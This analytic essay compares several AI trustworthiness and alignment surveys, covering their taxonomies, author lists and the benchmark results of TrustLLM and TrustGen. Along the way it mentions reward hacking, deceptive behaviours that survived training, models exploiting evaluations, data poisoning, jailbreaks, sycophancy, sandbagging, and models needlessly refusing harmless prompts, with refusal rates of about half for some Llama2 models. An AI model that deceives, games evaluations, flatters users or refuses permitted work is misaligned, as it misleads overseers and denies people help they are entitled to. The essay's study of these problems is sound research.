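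Suppose the training problems are easy enough for the evaluator to catch every mistake. A system whose goal is to be right and one whose goal is approval would then behave identically in training. They would differ only on harder problems, so this is a case of distribution shift. Ji and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralization. Strictly speaking, it differs from reward hacking because the feedback was correct and the system learned the wrong goal from it, but they admit that the two can be hard to tell apart. Adding harder problems to the training would help with goal misgeneralization, provided the evaluator could still judge the answers.

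For assurance, testers could give the system false statements and see whether it "proves" them. Others could examine its inner workings for signs that it had detected the flaw. Finding no problem would not be conclusive. Ji and colleagues cite research in which standard training methods failed to remove certain deceptive behaviours from models, and warn that systems may also learn to exploit evaluations.

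Governance would matter if a company wanted to sell the system, for example to engineers. The company could assess the risks before release, an outside auditor could repeat the tests, and a regulator could require reports of any failures after release. These measures would not make the proofs sounder, but they would limit the damage and reveal more failures.

The designers could then tighten the requirement, for instance by accepting only proofs that pass a proof-checking program. This remedy is not from the survey, but it shows why the process has to be a cycle. The next system could no longer succeed by fooling a person, but the program would check the proof only against the formal statement it was given. If that statement differed from what the mathematician meant, the system could produce a valid proof of the wrong statement, and the designers would have to revise the requirement again.

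### How TrustLLM arrived at eight dimensions

Sun and colleagues searched databases including ACM, IEEE Xplore and arXiv, using terms such as "LLM" and "trustworthiness". Two researchers independently screened the results for relevance and sound methods. The team then coded each paper by labelling its themes, and grouped the labels into areas such as safety mechanisms and ethical considerations. Two members checked the coding.

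Having two people screen the papers separately is a sensible guard against one person's taste. However, the description of the method omits how many papers were rejected, how often the two screeners agreed, and why they grouped the labels under eight headings rather than some other number. The search terms also favour researchers who use the word "trustworthy", and someone who studies how models leak personal data may never use it. The eight dimensions are a reasonable way to organise the field, but another team could have read the same papers and produced a different list.

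| Dimension | Meaning in TrustLLM | What the team tested |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Accurate information, facts and results | Misinformation, hallucination, sycophancy, correcting a user's false claims |
| Safety | No unsafe or illegal output, and healthy conversation | Jailbreaks, toxic language, misuse, needless refusals |
| Fairness | No biased or discriminatory outcomes | Stereotypes, disparagement, preference for one side of an argument |
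| Robustness | Steady performance in varied conditions | Noisy input and unfamiliar tasks |
| Privacy | Protection of people's autonomy, identity and dignity, and of their data | Awareness of privacy rules, leaks of training data |
| Machine ethics | Moral behaviour by machines | Moral judgements, choices of action, awareness of emotions |
| Transparency | How much information about a system is available to the people using it | Nothing |
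| Accountability | An obligation to explain and justify one's conduct to an authority | Nothing |

Sun and colleagues left transparency and accountability out of the tests because they are hard to benchmark. They explain that the right amount of transparency depends on the situation and on why people want the information. For accountability, they discuss four obstacles that Helen Nissenbaum identified in 1996: so many people build a system that no one person is responsible, faults seem inevitable, people blame the computer, and companies own software without accepting liability for it. Most of this concerns developers and the law, so asking a chatbot whether its maker would accept responsibility for an error would reveal very little.

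### How TrustGen drew on laws and company policies

A year later, the TrustGen team turned from a list of properties to a list of instructions. Governments and companies had each produced their own principles, some of them in conflict, and Huang and colleagues wanted a common starting point. They settled on eight guidelines, which in shortened form are:

1. Be fair, respect differences between users and uphold widely accepted values.
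2. Tell users what the model is for and what its limits are, and be open about information that helps people trust it.
3. Keep people in control at every stage, from design to use.
4. Make developers identifiable and responsible for what the model does.
5. Withstand attacks and cope with unusual inputs.
6. Be as helpful as possible without causing harm.
7. Give accurate information and admit uncertainty.
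8. Protect users' data, including what the model generates about them.

The process had more steps than TrustLLM's. Researchers from fields including law, medicine, robotics and computer security reviewed and summarised existing laws and policies, then held several rounds of discussion. A panel of experts and stakeholders voted on and ranked the draft guidelines, and the team finalised the list after the panel's feedback. Huang and colleagues don't describe who sat on the panel, how it voted or which proposals it rejected, so it is hard to judge how much the vote changed the guidelines. Their summary names legal compliance among the considerations behind the guidelines, but the list itself has only ethics, risk, users' needs and adaptability, which is a small sign that many people drafted the text.

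The European Union's AI Act had the most visible influence. It supports the guidelines on transparency, human control, responsibility, robustness and accuracy. For human control, Huang and colleagues quote an article of the Act about "high-risk" systems and apply its principle to all generative models, which extends it considerably. Britain's approach to regulation supports the guideline on robustness, and Canadian, Japanese and Australian documents support several others.

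Huang and colleagues use the AI Act less convincingly in their guideline on openness. They say that developers need not publish a model's design or the details of its training data, and they cite an article on confidentiality. As they quote it, the article requires authorities to protect information they obtain in their work, which is weak support for a rule about what developers may keep to themselves. The guideline is also a change from TrustLLM, in which Sun and colleagues called for transparency in both the models and the technology that makes them trustworthy.

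Company policies most clearly influenced the guideline about helpfulness. Huang and colleagues borrow a pair of questions from OpenAI's rules for its models. One user asks for tips on getting away with shoplifting, and another, who runs a shop, asks which methods to look out for. Under the guideline, the model may help only the shopkeeper. The example illustrates the principle well, but a shoplifter could easily get around the guideline by claiming to own a shop.

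The guidelines are voluntary and deliberately general. Huang and colleagues want them to provide shared principles while each developer chooses its own measures and standards. This makes the guidelines easier to accept across countries and industries, but two companies could follow all eight and still disagree about whether a particular model is trustworthy.

### The full-stack survey's life-cycle scheme

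Wang and colleagues sort the research by when a problem arises, which avoids the question of which properties matter most. Their stages are data preparation, pre-training (when a model learns from a huge collection of text), post-training (when developers adjust its behaviour), editing and "unlearning" (which change what a model knows without retraining it), and finally deployment and commercial use. For several stages, they cover attacks, defences and evaluation in turn.

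This works well for problems with a definite starting point, such as data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in a model's training text. Wang and colleagues cite research in which poisoned examples had lasting effects when they made up as little as 0.1% of the data. TrustLLM has no heading for data poisoning because its tests begin with a finished model. The full-stack survey would therefore be more useful to an engineer assembling a dataset, and TrustLLM to someone choosing between two chatbots.

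The disadvantage is that a single property is covered in several places, so a reader who wants to know how well models protect privacy has to collect the answer from the chapters on data, training and deployment. The life cycle also covers where the requirements come from in less depth than the alignment survey does. Wang and colleagues do discuss later updates and how to restore a model's safety after a breach, but their scheme mostly moves in one direction, whereas the alignment cycle returns to what people originally wanted.

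### Where sycophancy belongs

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Sun and colleagues place it under truthfulness and divide it into two kinds, one prompted by who the user appears to be and the other by the user's preferences. This makes sycophancy easy to measure and compare across models. Their results give the placement some support, because the less sycophantic models were better at pointing out factual errors in what users wrote.

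Some sycophancy still fits awkwardly under truthfulness. One of the datasets consists of 120 pairs of opposing opinions, and many opinions have no correct answer. A model that changes its opinion to please the user is unreliable, but it has not necessarily said anything false. The same pairs also appear under fairness, to test whether models favour one side. TrustGen kept sycophancy under truthfulness but gave honesty a separate heading, according to the contents list in Huang and colleagues' paper.

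The alignment survey groups sycophancy with other misaligned behaviours, close to deception and manipulation, which makes its causes easier to understand. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, a model that learns from their feedback will learn to agree, and assurance has to detect the result. But the survey doesn't score any models, and its definition is muddled. Ji and colleagues describe sycophancy as giving wrong answers to less educated users, which isn't flattery, and add in a footnote that the researchers who studied this behaviour called it sandbagging.

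The life-cycle scheme would most naturally put sycophancy in post-training, since Wang and colleagues describe alignment as the part of that stage that serves human preferences. That would direct developers to the examples of preferred answers used in training, which are probably the most practical place to intervene. However, a scheme organised largely around attacks and defences could easily miss sycophancy, because nobody attacks the model and the user may be happy with the answer.

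### Chinese and Western rules and values

None of the three studies that discuss laws at length gives Chinese and Western rules comparable treatment. In their governance chapter, Ji and colleagues name the European Union's AI Act and a proposed American framework, and describe voluntary commitments that seven American companies made to the US government. They name no Chinese regulation, although two-thirds of this version's authors were at Peking University and two others worked for Concordia AI. China's rules for generative AI services had taken effect in August 2023, about two months before the survey first appeared.

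The survey is more balanced on international agreements. It covers a 2019 G20 declaration, UNESCO's 2021 standard on AI ethics and the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, all of which China joined. The team may have concentrated on rules its English-speaking readers would know, but this is a guess.

Sun and colleagues' section on law discusses only European and American rules, including Italy's temporary block on ChatGPT in April 2023. Huang and colleagues support their eight guidelines with government documents from the European Union, the US, Britain, Canada, Japan and Australia. Their introduction also mentions rules for generative AI services without naming the country, and these could be Chinese.

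The sources also include few Chinese companies. TrustGen reviews the policies of 14 companies, including 11 American companies and one Chinese company, Zhipu AI. TrustLLM describes seven companies, of which only Baichuan is Chinese. Yet TrustLLM tested three Chinese models out of 16, and TrustGen tested five Chinese language models out of 19. Both teams therefore judged Chinese models by standards that drew very little on Chinese law or company policy.

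This probably makes little difference for many of the headings, since almost all governments want accurate answers and some protection of personal data. It matters more where the rules differ. For example, China's 2023 rules require generated content to uphold "core socialist values", and none of the eight guidelines covers such a requirement. A framework for use in several jurisdictions would have to specify whether a model that complies is respecting local law, failing a test of fairness or truthfulness, or both.

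Ji and colleagues define ethicality partly as following "global moral standards", but accept that universally consistent human values may not exist. They describe several attempts to find common ground, including Shalom Schwartz's questionnaires in 20 countries, which identified ten widely recognised values, but caution that such findings may not hold across all times and cultures. They add that asking everyone is difficult in practice because a third of the world's people have no internet access and so cannot take part in training AI systems.

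According to the survey, people must first decide which civilisations to include in international cooperation and whether their values can align. These are natural questions for a team from Beijing, Cambridge and California, but the survey doesn't answer them. Its overview of human values discusses cultural difference in general terms and names no specific disagreement between Chinese and Western users. That may have made it easier for the whole team to agree on the text, though there is no record of any argument about it.

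### Overlaps, competing definitions and later use

The same word often means different things in different schemes. In the alignment survey, resisting jailbreaks is part of robustness. Sun and colleagues put it under safety and reserve robustness for ordinary use, although one of their robustness datasets consists of adversarial attacks. Huang and colleagues include jailbreaks under both, as an example in their robustness guideline and as a safety test. A claim that one model is "more robust" than another is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which scheme it uses.

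"Alignment" causes even more confusion. In TrustLLM, Sun and colleagues call many models "overly aligned" because they refuse harmless requests. This makes no sense under the definition in Ji and colleagues' alignment survey, since a model that refuses a reasonable request is failing to do what people want and so is not aligned enough. They disagree because TrustLLM uses the word mainly for a stage of training, while the alignment survey uses it for the result.

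Trustworthiness has no settled definition either. Sun and colleagues say that a trustworthy model must "appropriately reflect" characteristics such as their eight, which leaves open what is appropriate and which other characteristics might qualify. They also describe DecodingTrust, an earlier benchmark whose eight perspectives include three kinds of robustness but not truthfulness. Meta's five pillars also omit truthfulness, but Huang and colleagues report that the software company Salesforce includes accuracy among its five principles. A model that often invents facts could therefore do well on Meta's list but not on Salesforce's.

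Some overlap between categories is unavoidable, and the teams mostly admit it. Wang and colleagues say that editing and unlearning methods have much in common and that they separated the two to help readers. Huang and colleagues found that the dimensions affect one another. This is a reason to be careful with any overall score, because a single weakness may count under several headings.

Ji and colleagues are equally frank about the breadth of their survey, saying that the boundaries of alignment are vague and disputed and that their broad view of it is "an explicit choice". This choice lets them include regulation and auditing, which a narrower survey could leave out, and gives newcomers an overview of nearly the whole field. But it also makes alignment hard to distinguish from AI safety in general. Malicious use is hard to classify because a system that faithfully helps a terrorist is aligned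 with its user and still a serious threat. Ji and colleagues place it on the boundary between the two, which they concede is blurring.

TrustGen keeps all eight of TrustLLM's dimensions, adds a ninth for the risks of advanced AI, and tests language models on seven of the nine. It tests text-to-image models on only five, leaving out machine ethics and advanced AI risks, so the framework does not fully transfer to other kinds of model.

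The distinction between forward and backward alignment has had less influence on the later surveys discussed here. TrustGen is organised by model type and dimension. The full-stack survey shares two authors, Jiaming Ji and Yaodong Yang, with the alignment survey, but it uses its own stages and treats alignment as one part of post-training rather than the whole cycle of training, testing and regulation.

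## Dividing the writing and crediting the authors

Little is public about how the teams on the four projects below divided the writing. The fullest account of who did what is usually a set of symbols beside the names on the first page, with a short key at the foot. CVs, code repositories and an employer's news page add a few details, but no list matching chapters to writers has turned up for any of the projects.

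### What the first pages record

| Project | Main authors | Corresponding authors |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment survey, February 2024 | 4 co-first authors out of 24 | Yaodong Yang |
| TrustLLM, January 2024 | 14 out of 67 with the mark "major contribution" | Lichao Sun and Yue Huang |
| TrustGen, February 2025 | 3 project co-leaders out of 66, and a group with the mark "major contribution" | Yue Huang and Xiangliang Zhang |
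| Full-stack survey, April 2025 | 2 co-first authors out of 103 | Zhenhong Zhou and Jiahao Wu |

None of these marks has a fixed meaning. A "major contribution" could be writing a chapter, running the tests or managing everyone else, and Sun and colleagues don't define the term beside their names. The mark separates about a fifth of the authors from the other 53, who are listed almost alphabetically, so readers can't tell a professor who redrafted a chapter from one who only approved the final text.

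Being a corresponding author doesn't reliably indicate seniority either. The alignment survey lists Yang, the professor, while TrustLLM lists a professor and an undergraduate. TrustGen lists Huang again, along with Xiangliang Zhang, the last of its 66 authors. The full-stack survey's corresponding authors are third and fourth on a list of 103.

For the alignment survey, the contacts for corrections are more informative than the marks about who did the writing. In November 2023 Ji and colleagues put a page about the survey on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It gives the personal Gmail addresses of six students, who are the first six people on the author list: Jiaming Ji, Tianyi Qiu, Boyuan Chen, Borong Zhang, Hantao Lou and Kaile Wang. The students ask readers to write to one of them and copy in the other five, and they promise to answer every message. Yang's address isn't there. Since the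 six students offer to answer questions about the text, they presumably know it well and were probably the core of the writing team.

Wang and colleagues give five contacts for the full-stack survey: the two co-first authors, the two corresponding authors and Yang Liu of Nanyang Technological University, whose name comes last. The other 98 authors are listed with an institution but no role.

A code repository can be a better record than any of this, because it logs who changed each file and when. The alignment survey's repository doesn't show who wrote the survey. The team describes it on the front page as "not the main focus" of the project, and in May 2025 its latest change was still from 2 November 2023, the day after the team created it, so the students must have written the survey somewhere else. TrustLLM's code is on an account called HowieHwong, the name in Huang's e-mail address,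 so Huang probably managed the code. TrustGen's code is on an account in the project's name, which doesn't indicate who managed it.

### Whether specialists wrote their own chapters

Zhonghao He reports writing the overview of interpretability for the alignment survey, which is the best-documented case of a specialist writing a particular part. Ji and colleagues announced the survey on LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers post. They asked readers to point out missing references and anything unclear or wrong, but did not say who had written what.

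A later paper in Chinese, *Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), gives another hint about the core team. It presents the same four objectives in 21 pages for a national conference on computational linguistics in Taiyuan. Its only authors are Ji, Qiu, Boyuan Chen and Yang, so it omits the survey's outside authors and its fourth co-first author. Crediting only these four is right if they wrote a new text from their own knowledge, but if they condensed the English survey, the Chinese paper may draw on the other writers' work. Comparing the two texts, starting with interpretability, would probably show which they did.

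TrustGen seems the most likely of these surveys to have sections written by specialists. Its discussion chapter has 19 short essays in about 16 pages. The first nine have general titles, such as one arguing that trustworthiness should not come at the expense of usefulness. Most of the last ten cover narrower subjects, including cybersecurity, medicine, robotics and the use of AI in science, and several have titles that could belong to separate papers. One author works at Massachusetts General Hospital and could well have written the essay on medicine. But the contents list doesn't name each essay's author, and a small core team could also have written all 19.

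Wang and colleagues outline the full-stack survey chapter by chapter in their introduction but don't say who wrote each chapter. Every chapter ends with a "roadmap" and a "perspective" on future research. This shared format would help keep the chapters consistent if different groups wrote them, but a single editor might also have chosen it for the reader's convenience. With so many papers to cover, it seems almost certain that Wang and colleagues divided the work at least partly by subject.

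Bhavya Kailkhura, one of TrustLLM's 53 senior authors, works at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American government laboratory. In an article from the laboratory, Kailkhura calls the project "a large-scale effort" and adds, "You cannot solve these problems on your own." According to the article, Lehigh University led the study and Kailkhura joined collaborators around the world. The article doesn't specify what Kailkhura contributed, such as a chapter or a set of tests.

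### Changes in the author lists

| Version | Authors | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment survey, October 2023 | 25 | Yingshan Lei is the 16th author |
| Alignment survey, February 2024 | 24 | Lei is no longer an author |
| Alignment survey, 2025 journal version | 29 | Lukas Vierling is among the new authors |
| TrustLLM, January 2024 | 67 | Sun is first and Huang second, with 14 main contributors |
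| TrustLLM, 2024 conference version | 71 | Huang is first and Sun second, with 16 main contributors |

A 2024 version of the alignment survey lists Lei in the acknowledgements, among eight people thanked for feedback on the manuscript. Ji and colleagues do not explain why Lei is no longer listed as an author. Anyone who copies the ready-made citation from the survey's GitHub page will still credit Lei as an author, because it has the original 25 names.

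*Position*, the conference version of TrustLLM, lists Huang before Sun but still marks both as main contributors and corresponding authors. The order matters because researchers usually cite a long paper by its first author, so the same study is "Sun and colleagues" or "Huang and colleagues" depending on the version. First authorship also counts for a good deal when universities hire computer scientists, and Huang was at a much earlier career stage than Sun.

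The conference version has four authors who were not on the January preprint. Yuan Li and Hanchi Sun, both affiliated with Lehigh, joined the main contributors. The alphabetical list gained Joaquin Vanschoren of Eindhoven University of Technology and Bertie Vidgen of Oxford and MLCommons, an industry body that builds benchmarks. The conference version also dropped the footnote about visiting students, as TrustGen later did.

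Credit shifted further in TrustGen. Sun, who was first in the original TrustLLM preprint, is 44th of 66, and two of the visiting students lead the project with Huang. Xiangliang Zhang moved from the alphabetical list to last place and became one of the corresponding authors. The names in TrustGen aren't in alphabetical order, so the order probably reflects roles to some extent, but Huang and colleagues don't explain it beyond the marks.

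No public explanation has turned up for any of these changes. Author order can change because of new work, a new agreement or the publication venue's conventions, and the lists alone do not show which.

### By chapter, by layer or by experiment

A team can give each chapter to a different writer or small group. This makes the best use of specialists and is fast, since everyone can write at once. The main drawback is that nobody may read the chapters side by side.

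The full-stack survey, which has 103 authors, gives the same advice twice in its section on pre-training data. A paragraph headed "Mitigation strategies" comes directly before one headed "Mitigation measures", and both recommend filtering out toxic text and removing duplicate text, citing the same two papers. Two writers may have each written a version without noticing the overlap, or one writer may have forgotten to delete a draft.

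TrustGen also covers some topics twice. One chapter discusses trustworthiness in particular uses, including medicine, robots and other embodied AI, and collaboration between people and AI. The next chapter, a set of essays, returns to all three. Some of this overlap may be deliberate, with one chapter reviewing research and the next giving opinions, but a reader who wants everything on medicine has to look in both.

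The alignment survey has smaller slips of this kind. A 2024 version sets out to explain techniques for checking a system's values "in three parts" but names only two. Its governance chapter and conclusion both discuss whose values AI systems should follow, with overlapping remarks on using democratic methods to find out. These are minor faults in a long text, and one careful editor could easily catch them.

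Dividing the work by layer, so that a small core writes nearly everything and a larger group of advisers comments on it, avoids most of these problems. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* describes itself this way, with a few major contributors and many advisers. A small core is more likely to use terms consistently, and readers know who is responsible for the text. However, the core members have to write about subjects they may barely know. The advisers' credit is also very hard to assess, because an adviser might have prevented a serious mistake in a chapter or only sent a brief comment.

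The alignment survey seems to combine the two methods, with a core of about six students and at least one outside specialist. TrustLLM also seems to have had layers of contributors, judging by the marks in its author list, although its authors may have divided the testing differently from the writing.

Dividing by experiment means that a small group handles one property, such as privacy, from choosing the datasets to writing up the results. TrustLLM would suit this approach well, because each of the six properties it tests has its own chapter. Of the three ways to divide the work, this one may offer the strongest accountability, since outsiders can rerun a test if the team publishes its data and code, and can find an error without knowing who made it.

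Consistency is harder, because different tests can favor opposite behavior. A model that refuses more often tends to do better on tests of jailbreak resistance and worse on tests of needless refusal. In the conference version of TrustLLM, Huang and colleagues report that Llama2-7b, one of Meta's smaller models, refused 57% of harmless prompts. A group working only on jailbreaks could have praised the same caution. Somebody has to compare the chapters before the team can draw conclusions about a model as a whole.

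All three methods therefore need a final editor with the authority to cut other people's work. This may be awkward when a student is editing a well-known professor's chapter, which is probably one reason long surveys are so often repetitive.

### What authorship rules require

The 2025 version of the alignment survey appeared in ACM Computing Surveys, a journal published by the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). This professional society has unusually strict rules on authorship. ACM (2023) requires every author to be an identifiable person, to make a substantial intellectual contribution to some part of the work, and to take full responsibility for all of it. Everyone who meets these criteria should be listed as an author. In the policy's example, a sufficient contribution combines helping to conceive, design and analyse a study with drafting or revising the text.

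Taken literally, full responsibility would require Zhonghao He to answer for the alignment survey's pages on regulation as well as those on interpretability. If the same rule applied to TrustGen, each of its 66 authors would be vouching for more than 230 pages, including tests of image generators that many of them may never have used. ACM adds, however, that it will not necessarily hold all authors equally accountable, and that penalties for misconduct can depend on what each person did, which requires someone to know how the work was divided.

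Other publishers' rules differ on this point. The Council of Science Editors' *Authorship and Authorship Responsibilities* quotes a standard from McNutt and colleagues under which authors are personally accountable for their own contributions. They must also approve the submitted version and help address questions about the work's accuracy. This suits a large survey much better, because a privacy specialist can honestly agree to these terms without having checked the robotics chapter.

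In contrast, Cambridge University Press' *Authorship and contributorship* makes authors accountable for all aspects of the work but is looser about what they must contribute. It joins its criteria with "and/or", so taken literally, someone who only approved the final version could qualify by accepting that accountability. Almost any adviser could become an author this way, though presumably the publisher doesn't intend that.

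De Gruyter Brill's *Authorship Policy* has probably the most useful test for a long author list. Each author must be able to identify which co-author is responsible for which part of the work. The core students on the alignment survey could probably do this from memory. The 60th author of the full-stack survey is much less likely to be able to name whoever wrote about data poisoning, unless the team kept an internal list. These rules bind only authors who publish with the press that set them, so they don't show that the full-stack team did anything wrong.

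ACM allows only one corresponding author per paper, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. That person collects declarations of conflicts of interest and a permanent identification number from each of the others. Three of the four projects, TrustLLM, TrustGen and the full-stack survey, have two corresponding authors each and would have had to choose one under this rule.

The Contributor Roles Taxonomy, or CRediT, is a standard way to record roles. Its 14 categories include software, supervision, writing the original draft, and reviewing and editing. ACM recommends using them in the acknowledgements to thank people for specific roles when they did not do enough to be authors. Its policy does not ask for the same information about authors. As a result, the alignment survey thanks Yi Qu, who isn't an author, for designing and refining the figures, but its first page gives less detail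 about what most of the authors did.

### The dispute over very long author lists

The simplest argument for a long author list is that many people did the work, and ACM's rules forbid leaving out anyone who made a substantial contribution. ACM also forbids a team to sign under a group name such as "the TrustLLM team", so a big team that follows the rules will have a long list. When lists are kept short, students and visitors are most at risk of being left off. They have the least power to complain, and in some laboratories a line on their CV is all they receive for their work.

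Critics can still doubt that every name on such a list belongs there. ACM reports a "dramatic rise" in unacceptable authorship practices in recent years, and two of them are easy to imagine in a survey with dozens of professors. Guest authorship means adding an influential person who contributed little, in the hope of getting the paper accepted. Gift authorship means offering authorship as a reward, and ACM's example is offering it in exchange for reviewing a paper before submission. There is no evidence of either practice in these surveys, but readers cannot rule them out for TrustLLM's 53 senior authors, and those who earned their place have no way to prove it.

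The alignment survey thanks eight people for feedback instead of listing them as authors, which fits ACM's rules well. Other cases are less clear. A professor whose comments on a draft lead to a new chapter heading, for example, has arguably helped design the survey as well as review it. Each team has to decide for itself when feedback counts as authorship.

A more serious objection is that the diffuse responsibility Sun and colleagues discuss in AI systems also applies to their own paper, which has 67 authors. If a reader finds that TrustLLM misdescribes a privacy test, Sun and Huang have to answer for it, whoever ran the test. Defenders can reply that answering for errors is the corresponding authors' job, and that a published dataset protects readers better than an admission of error. This defence works for the experiments but less well for the judgements in a survey, such as which papers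 to leave out, because no one can rerun those.

Long author lists also make credit less valuable. A hiring committee that sees TrustLLM on a CV learns very little unless the candidate is one of the 14 main contributors. The marks identifying those 14 largely solve the problem for them but make it worse for everyone else, since the absence of a mark suggests a minor role even for someone who spent weeks on a chapter.

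A contribution statement would meet most of these objections and add only about half a page to a document of more than a hundred. It could record that one person drafted the chapter on fairness, another ran the privacy tests and 20 others each reviewed a chapter. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, in a passage reproduced in the NC State Faculty Senate's *NCSU Authorship Values* (2024), argues that such statements remove much of the ambiguity about who contributed what, but concedes that they leave open how much a person must do to count as an author. They also depend on the team's honesty, since a corresponding author willing to add a guest author could also invent a role for one. But inventing a role is riskier than only adding a name, because a colleague who did the work can read the statement and object.

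## Running a shared evaluation of models

A survey team that also runs experiments has to agree on its prompts (the exact text it sends to a model), settings, scoring rules and checks, because scores may not be comparable if two people test the same chatbot with differently worded questions. The TrustLLM and TrustGen teams each did this across dozens of institutions. Their scores, from January 2024 and February 2025, are now out of date because developers have replaced most of the models. The methods and some of the datasets are still in use.

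### What the TrustLLM team standardised

Sun and colleagues tested four proprietary models, which people can use only through a company's service, and 12 open ones, which anyone can download. The proprietary models were OpenAI's ChatGPT and GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and Baidu's ERNIE. The team built five of the benchmark's more than 30 datasets and took nearly all the others from earlier research.

Each task had a fixed prompt. The team almost never included worked examples, because the choice of examples can change a model's score. It set the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, to 0 for tasks with a fixed set of possible answers and to 1 for open-ended tasks, to draw out a wider range of behaviour, including the worst.

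Paying people to read all the answers would have cost too much, so software did most of the scoring. Scripts searched for keywords such as "yes" and "no", a small language model sorted answers into refusals and non-refusals, and ChatGPT or GPT-4 judged the more complicated replies. Sun and colleagues say the small model detects refusals almost as well as human raters.

Access to the models was harder to standardise. The team gives version numbers for several open models but none for ChatGPT or GPT-4, so another laboratory couldn't be sure of testing the same versions. It also ran PaLM 2 with Google's safety filter switched off, because the filter left many replies empty. PaLM 2's safety scores are therefore for the model without one of its normal protections.

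We found no record of which institution ran which test. That information would be useful because some authors worked for companies with an interest in the results. Microsoft employed several of the authors, had a model, WizardLM, in the test, and supported Sun and Huang through a research award. WizardLM's middling results show no sign of favouritism, which the shared prompts and published code make harder to hide.

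### One task from question to score

The test of recognising stereotypes, in which GPT-4 came first with 65%, illustrates the procedure. Sun and colleagues took 734 items from StereoSet, an existing dataset about race, religion, gender and profession. One item describes a man from Somalia who is grateful to his new homeland and "was a refugee from extremists and warlords". They prompted the models to choose one of three numbered options for each text: a stereotype, the opposite of one, or unrelated and meaningless.

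Suppose the model answers "1", meaning that the item is a stereotype. A script extracts the number, or ChatGPT or GPT-4 does if the number is surrounded by other text. StereoSet labels the item a stereotype, so the answer is correct. The model's score is its accuracy, the number of correct answers divided by the number of items.

GPT-4 scored 65.6%, or roughly 480 correct answers. PaLM 2 (63.4%), Llama2-70b (61.6%) and ChatGPT (60.8%) were close behind. Guessing at random would give about 33%, and Oasst-12b, an open model, got 32.7%. With 734 items, GPT-4's score has a margin of error of about ±3.4 percentage points, so its lead over PaLM 2 may be luck. In Sun and colleagues' own results, PaLM 2 beat GPT-4 on gender, 64.1% to 62.1%, although they write that GPT-4 did best in every category.

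Errors in the dataset may account for some of the missing 35%. Sun and colleagues print one example about "the son of a New England Brahmin", which StereoSet files under religion and labels the opposite of a stereotype. The phrase refers to the old, wealthy families of Boston and has nothing to do with Hinduism. A model that chose "unrelated" for this reason would lose a point. Finding out how common such mistakes are would require checking all 734 items.

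### What the tests found in 2024

Sun and colleagues concluded that proprietary models were generally more trustworthy than open ones. The averages below, calculated from their results with equal weight for each model, mostly support this, but the gap depends heavily on which models are included.

| Test | Proprietary (4 models) | Proprietary without PaLM 2 | Open (12 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising stereotypes | 59% | 57% | 43% |
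| Refusing harmful requests | 80% | 91% | 74% |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 81% | 92% | 73% |
| Refusing harmless requests (lower is better) | 25% | 21% | 21% |

The gap between proprietary and open models on jailbreaks is eight points with PaLM 2 included and 19 without it. The open models also varied widely. Meta's three Llama2 models resisted between 95% and 97% of jailbreaks, more than GPT-4 (91%), while Baichuan-13b resisted 25%. The other open models were weaker on average than the proprietary ones, but Llama2's results show that openness was not the cause. Developers' differing effort on safety training seems a likelier explanation.

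That caution also led to needless refusals. The team measured these with XSTest, a set of 200 harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a Windows process (close a program). Llama2-13b refused 55% of them and Llama2-7b 49%, although the summary in both versions of TrustLLM gives 57% for Llama2-7b. GPT-4 refused 8.5%.

Sun and colleagues observe that the models with the most needless refusals were also better at resisting misuse and jailbreaks, and suspect that many had merely memorised dangerous-sounding words. But the correlation between refusing harmless prompts and resisting jailbreaks is weak, at only about 0.2 across all 16 models, where 1 would be a perfect match. GPT-4 and WizardLM did well on both tests, so it was evidently possible, even in 2024, to build a model that resisted most jailbreaks without refusing many harmless prompts. WizardLM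 refused 6% of the harmless prompts and resisted 87% of the jailbreaks.

The models' results also varied widely on other tests. Llama2-13b agreed with 0.5% of stereotyped sentences and Oasst-12b with 72% (the summary says "nearly 60%", but that is the second-worst model's figure). ChatGPT's judgements about the use of private information correlated with people's at 0.665, while Oasst-12b's correlation was slightly negative. But nearly every model revealed some personal information from a collection of emails by employees of the American company Enron.

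Sun and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be more trustworthy across the whole benchmark. This was encouraging because it suggested that progress in either capability or trustworthiness would bring progress in the other.

### Why TrustGen generated its tests

A fixed test becomes less useful over time because its questions circulate online, models may memorise them during training, and new kinds of failure appear that it doesn't cover. Huang and colleagues also considered it impractical to organise another huge evaluation every time companies released new models. They therefore built TrustGen, a system with three modules that produces new questions whenever someone runs it.

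The "metadata curator" collects raw material from existing datasets, web searches or new text written by a language model. The "test case builder" turns the material into questions. For example, it can turn a note that spitting in public is uncivilised into a question about whether spitting in public is good behaviour, with "No" as the correct answer. The "contextual variator" then rewrites the question, such as by paraphrasing it, changing its length or turning a multiple-choice question into an open one.

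People check whether rewriting has changed the meaning of each generated item and whether the item still tests what it should. Some tests skip a module. For example, the robustness test for language models skips the variator, because rewriting could correct the spelling mistakes that the team put in on purpose.

The final score runs from 0 to 100. Where a low result is good, as with needless refusals, the system subtracts it from the maximum so that higher is always better. It then averages the tasks within each dimension. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for instance, scored 89.17 for recognising stereotypes, 57.00 for refusing to disparage groups of people and 94.67 for staying neutral between opposing preferences. Its fairness score is the average:

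(89.17 + 57.00 + 94.67) / 3 = 80.28

The overall score is the equally weighted average of all the dimensions, seven for language models. A hospital that cares mostly about privacy should therefore look at the separate scores.

### TrustGen's results in early 2025

| Kind of model | Highest score | Best open model | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-image (8 models) | CogView-3-Plus, 75.0 | CogView-3-Plus, 75.0 | HunyuanDiT, 68.8 |
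| Language (19 models) | o1-mini, 82.8 | Llama-3.1-70B, 82.4 | Claude-3-Haiku, 74.9 |
| Vision-language (10 models) | Claude-3.5-Sonnet, 75.5 | Llama-3.2-11B-V, 64.9 | Llama-3.2-90B-V, 47.3 |

Huang and colleagues concluded that open models had nearly caught up and that leading models generally scored within 10 points of one another. For language models, their main evidence was that Llama-3.1-70B almost equalled GPT-4o. However, the summary table in the February 2025 version seems to contain a copying error. For 16 of the 19 language models, the privacy score is identical to the fairness score, to two decimal places. The chapter on privacy gives different figures for all 16. Putting those figures into the averages changes the ranking:

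| Language model | Printed score | Score with the privacy chapter's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 82.7 | 84.3 |
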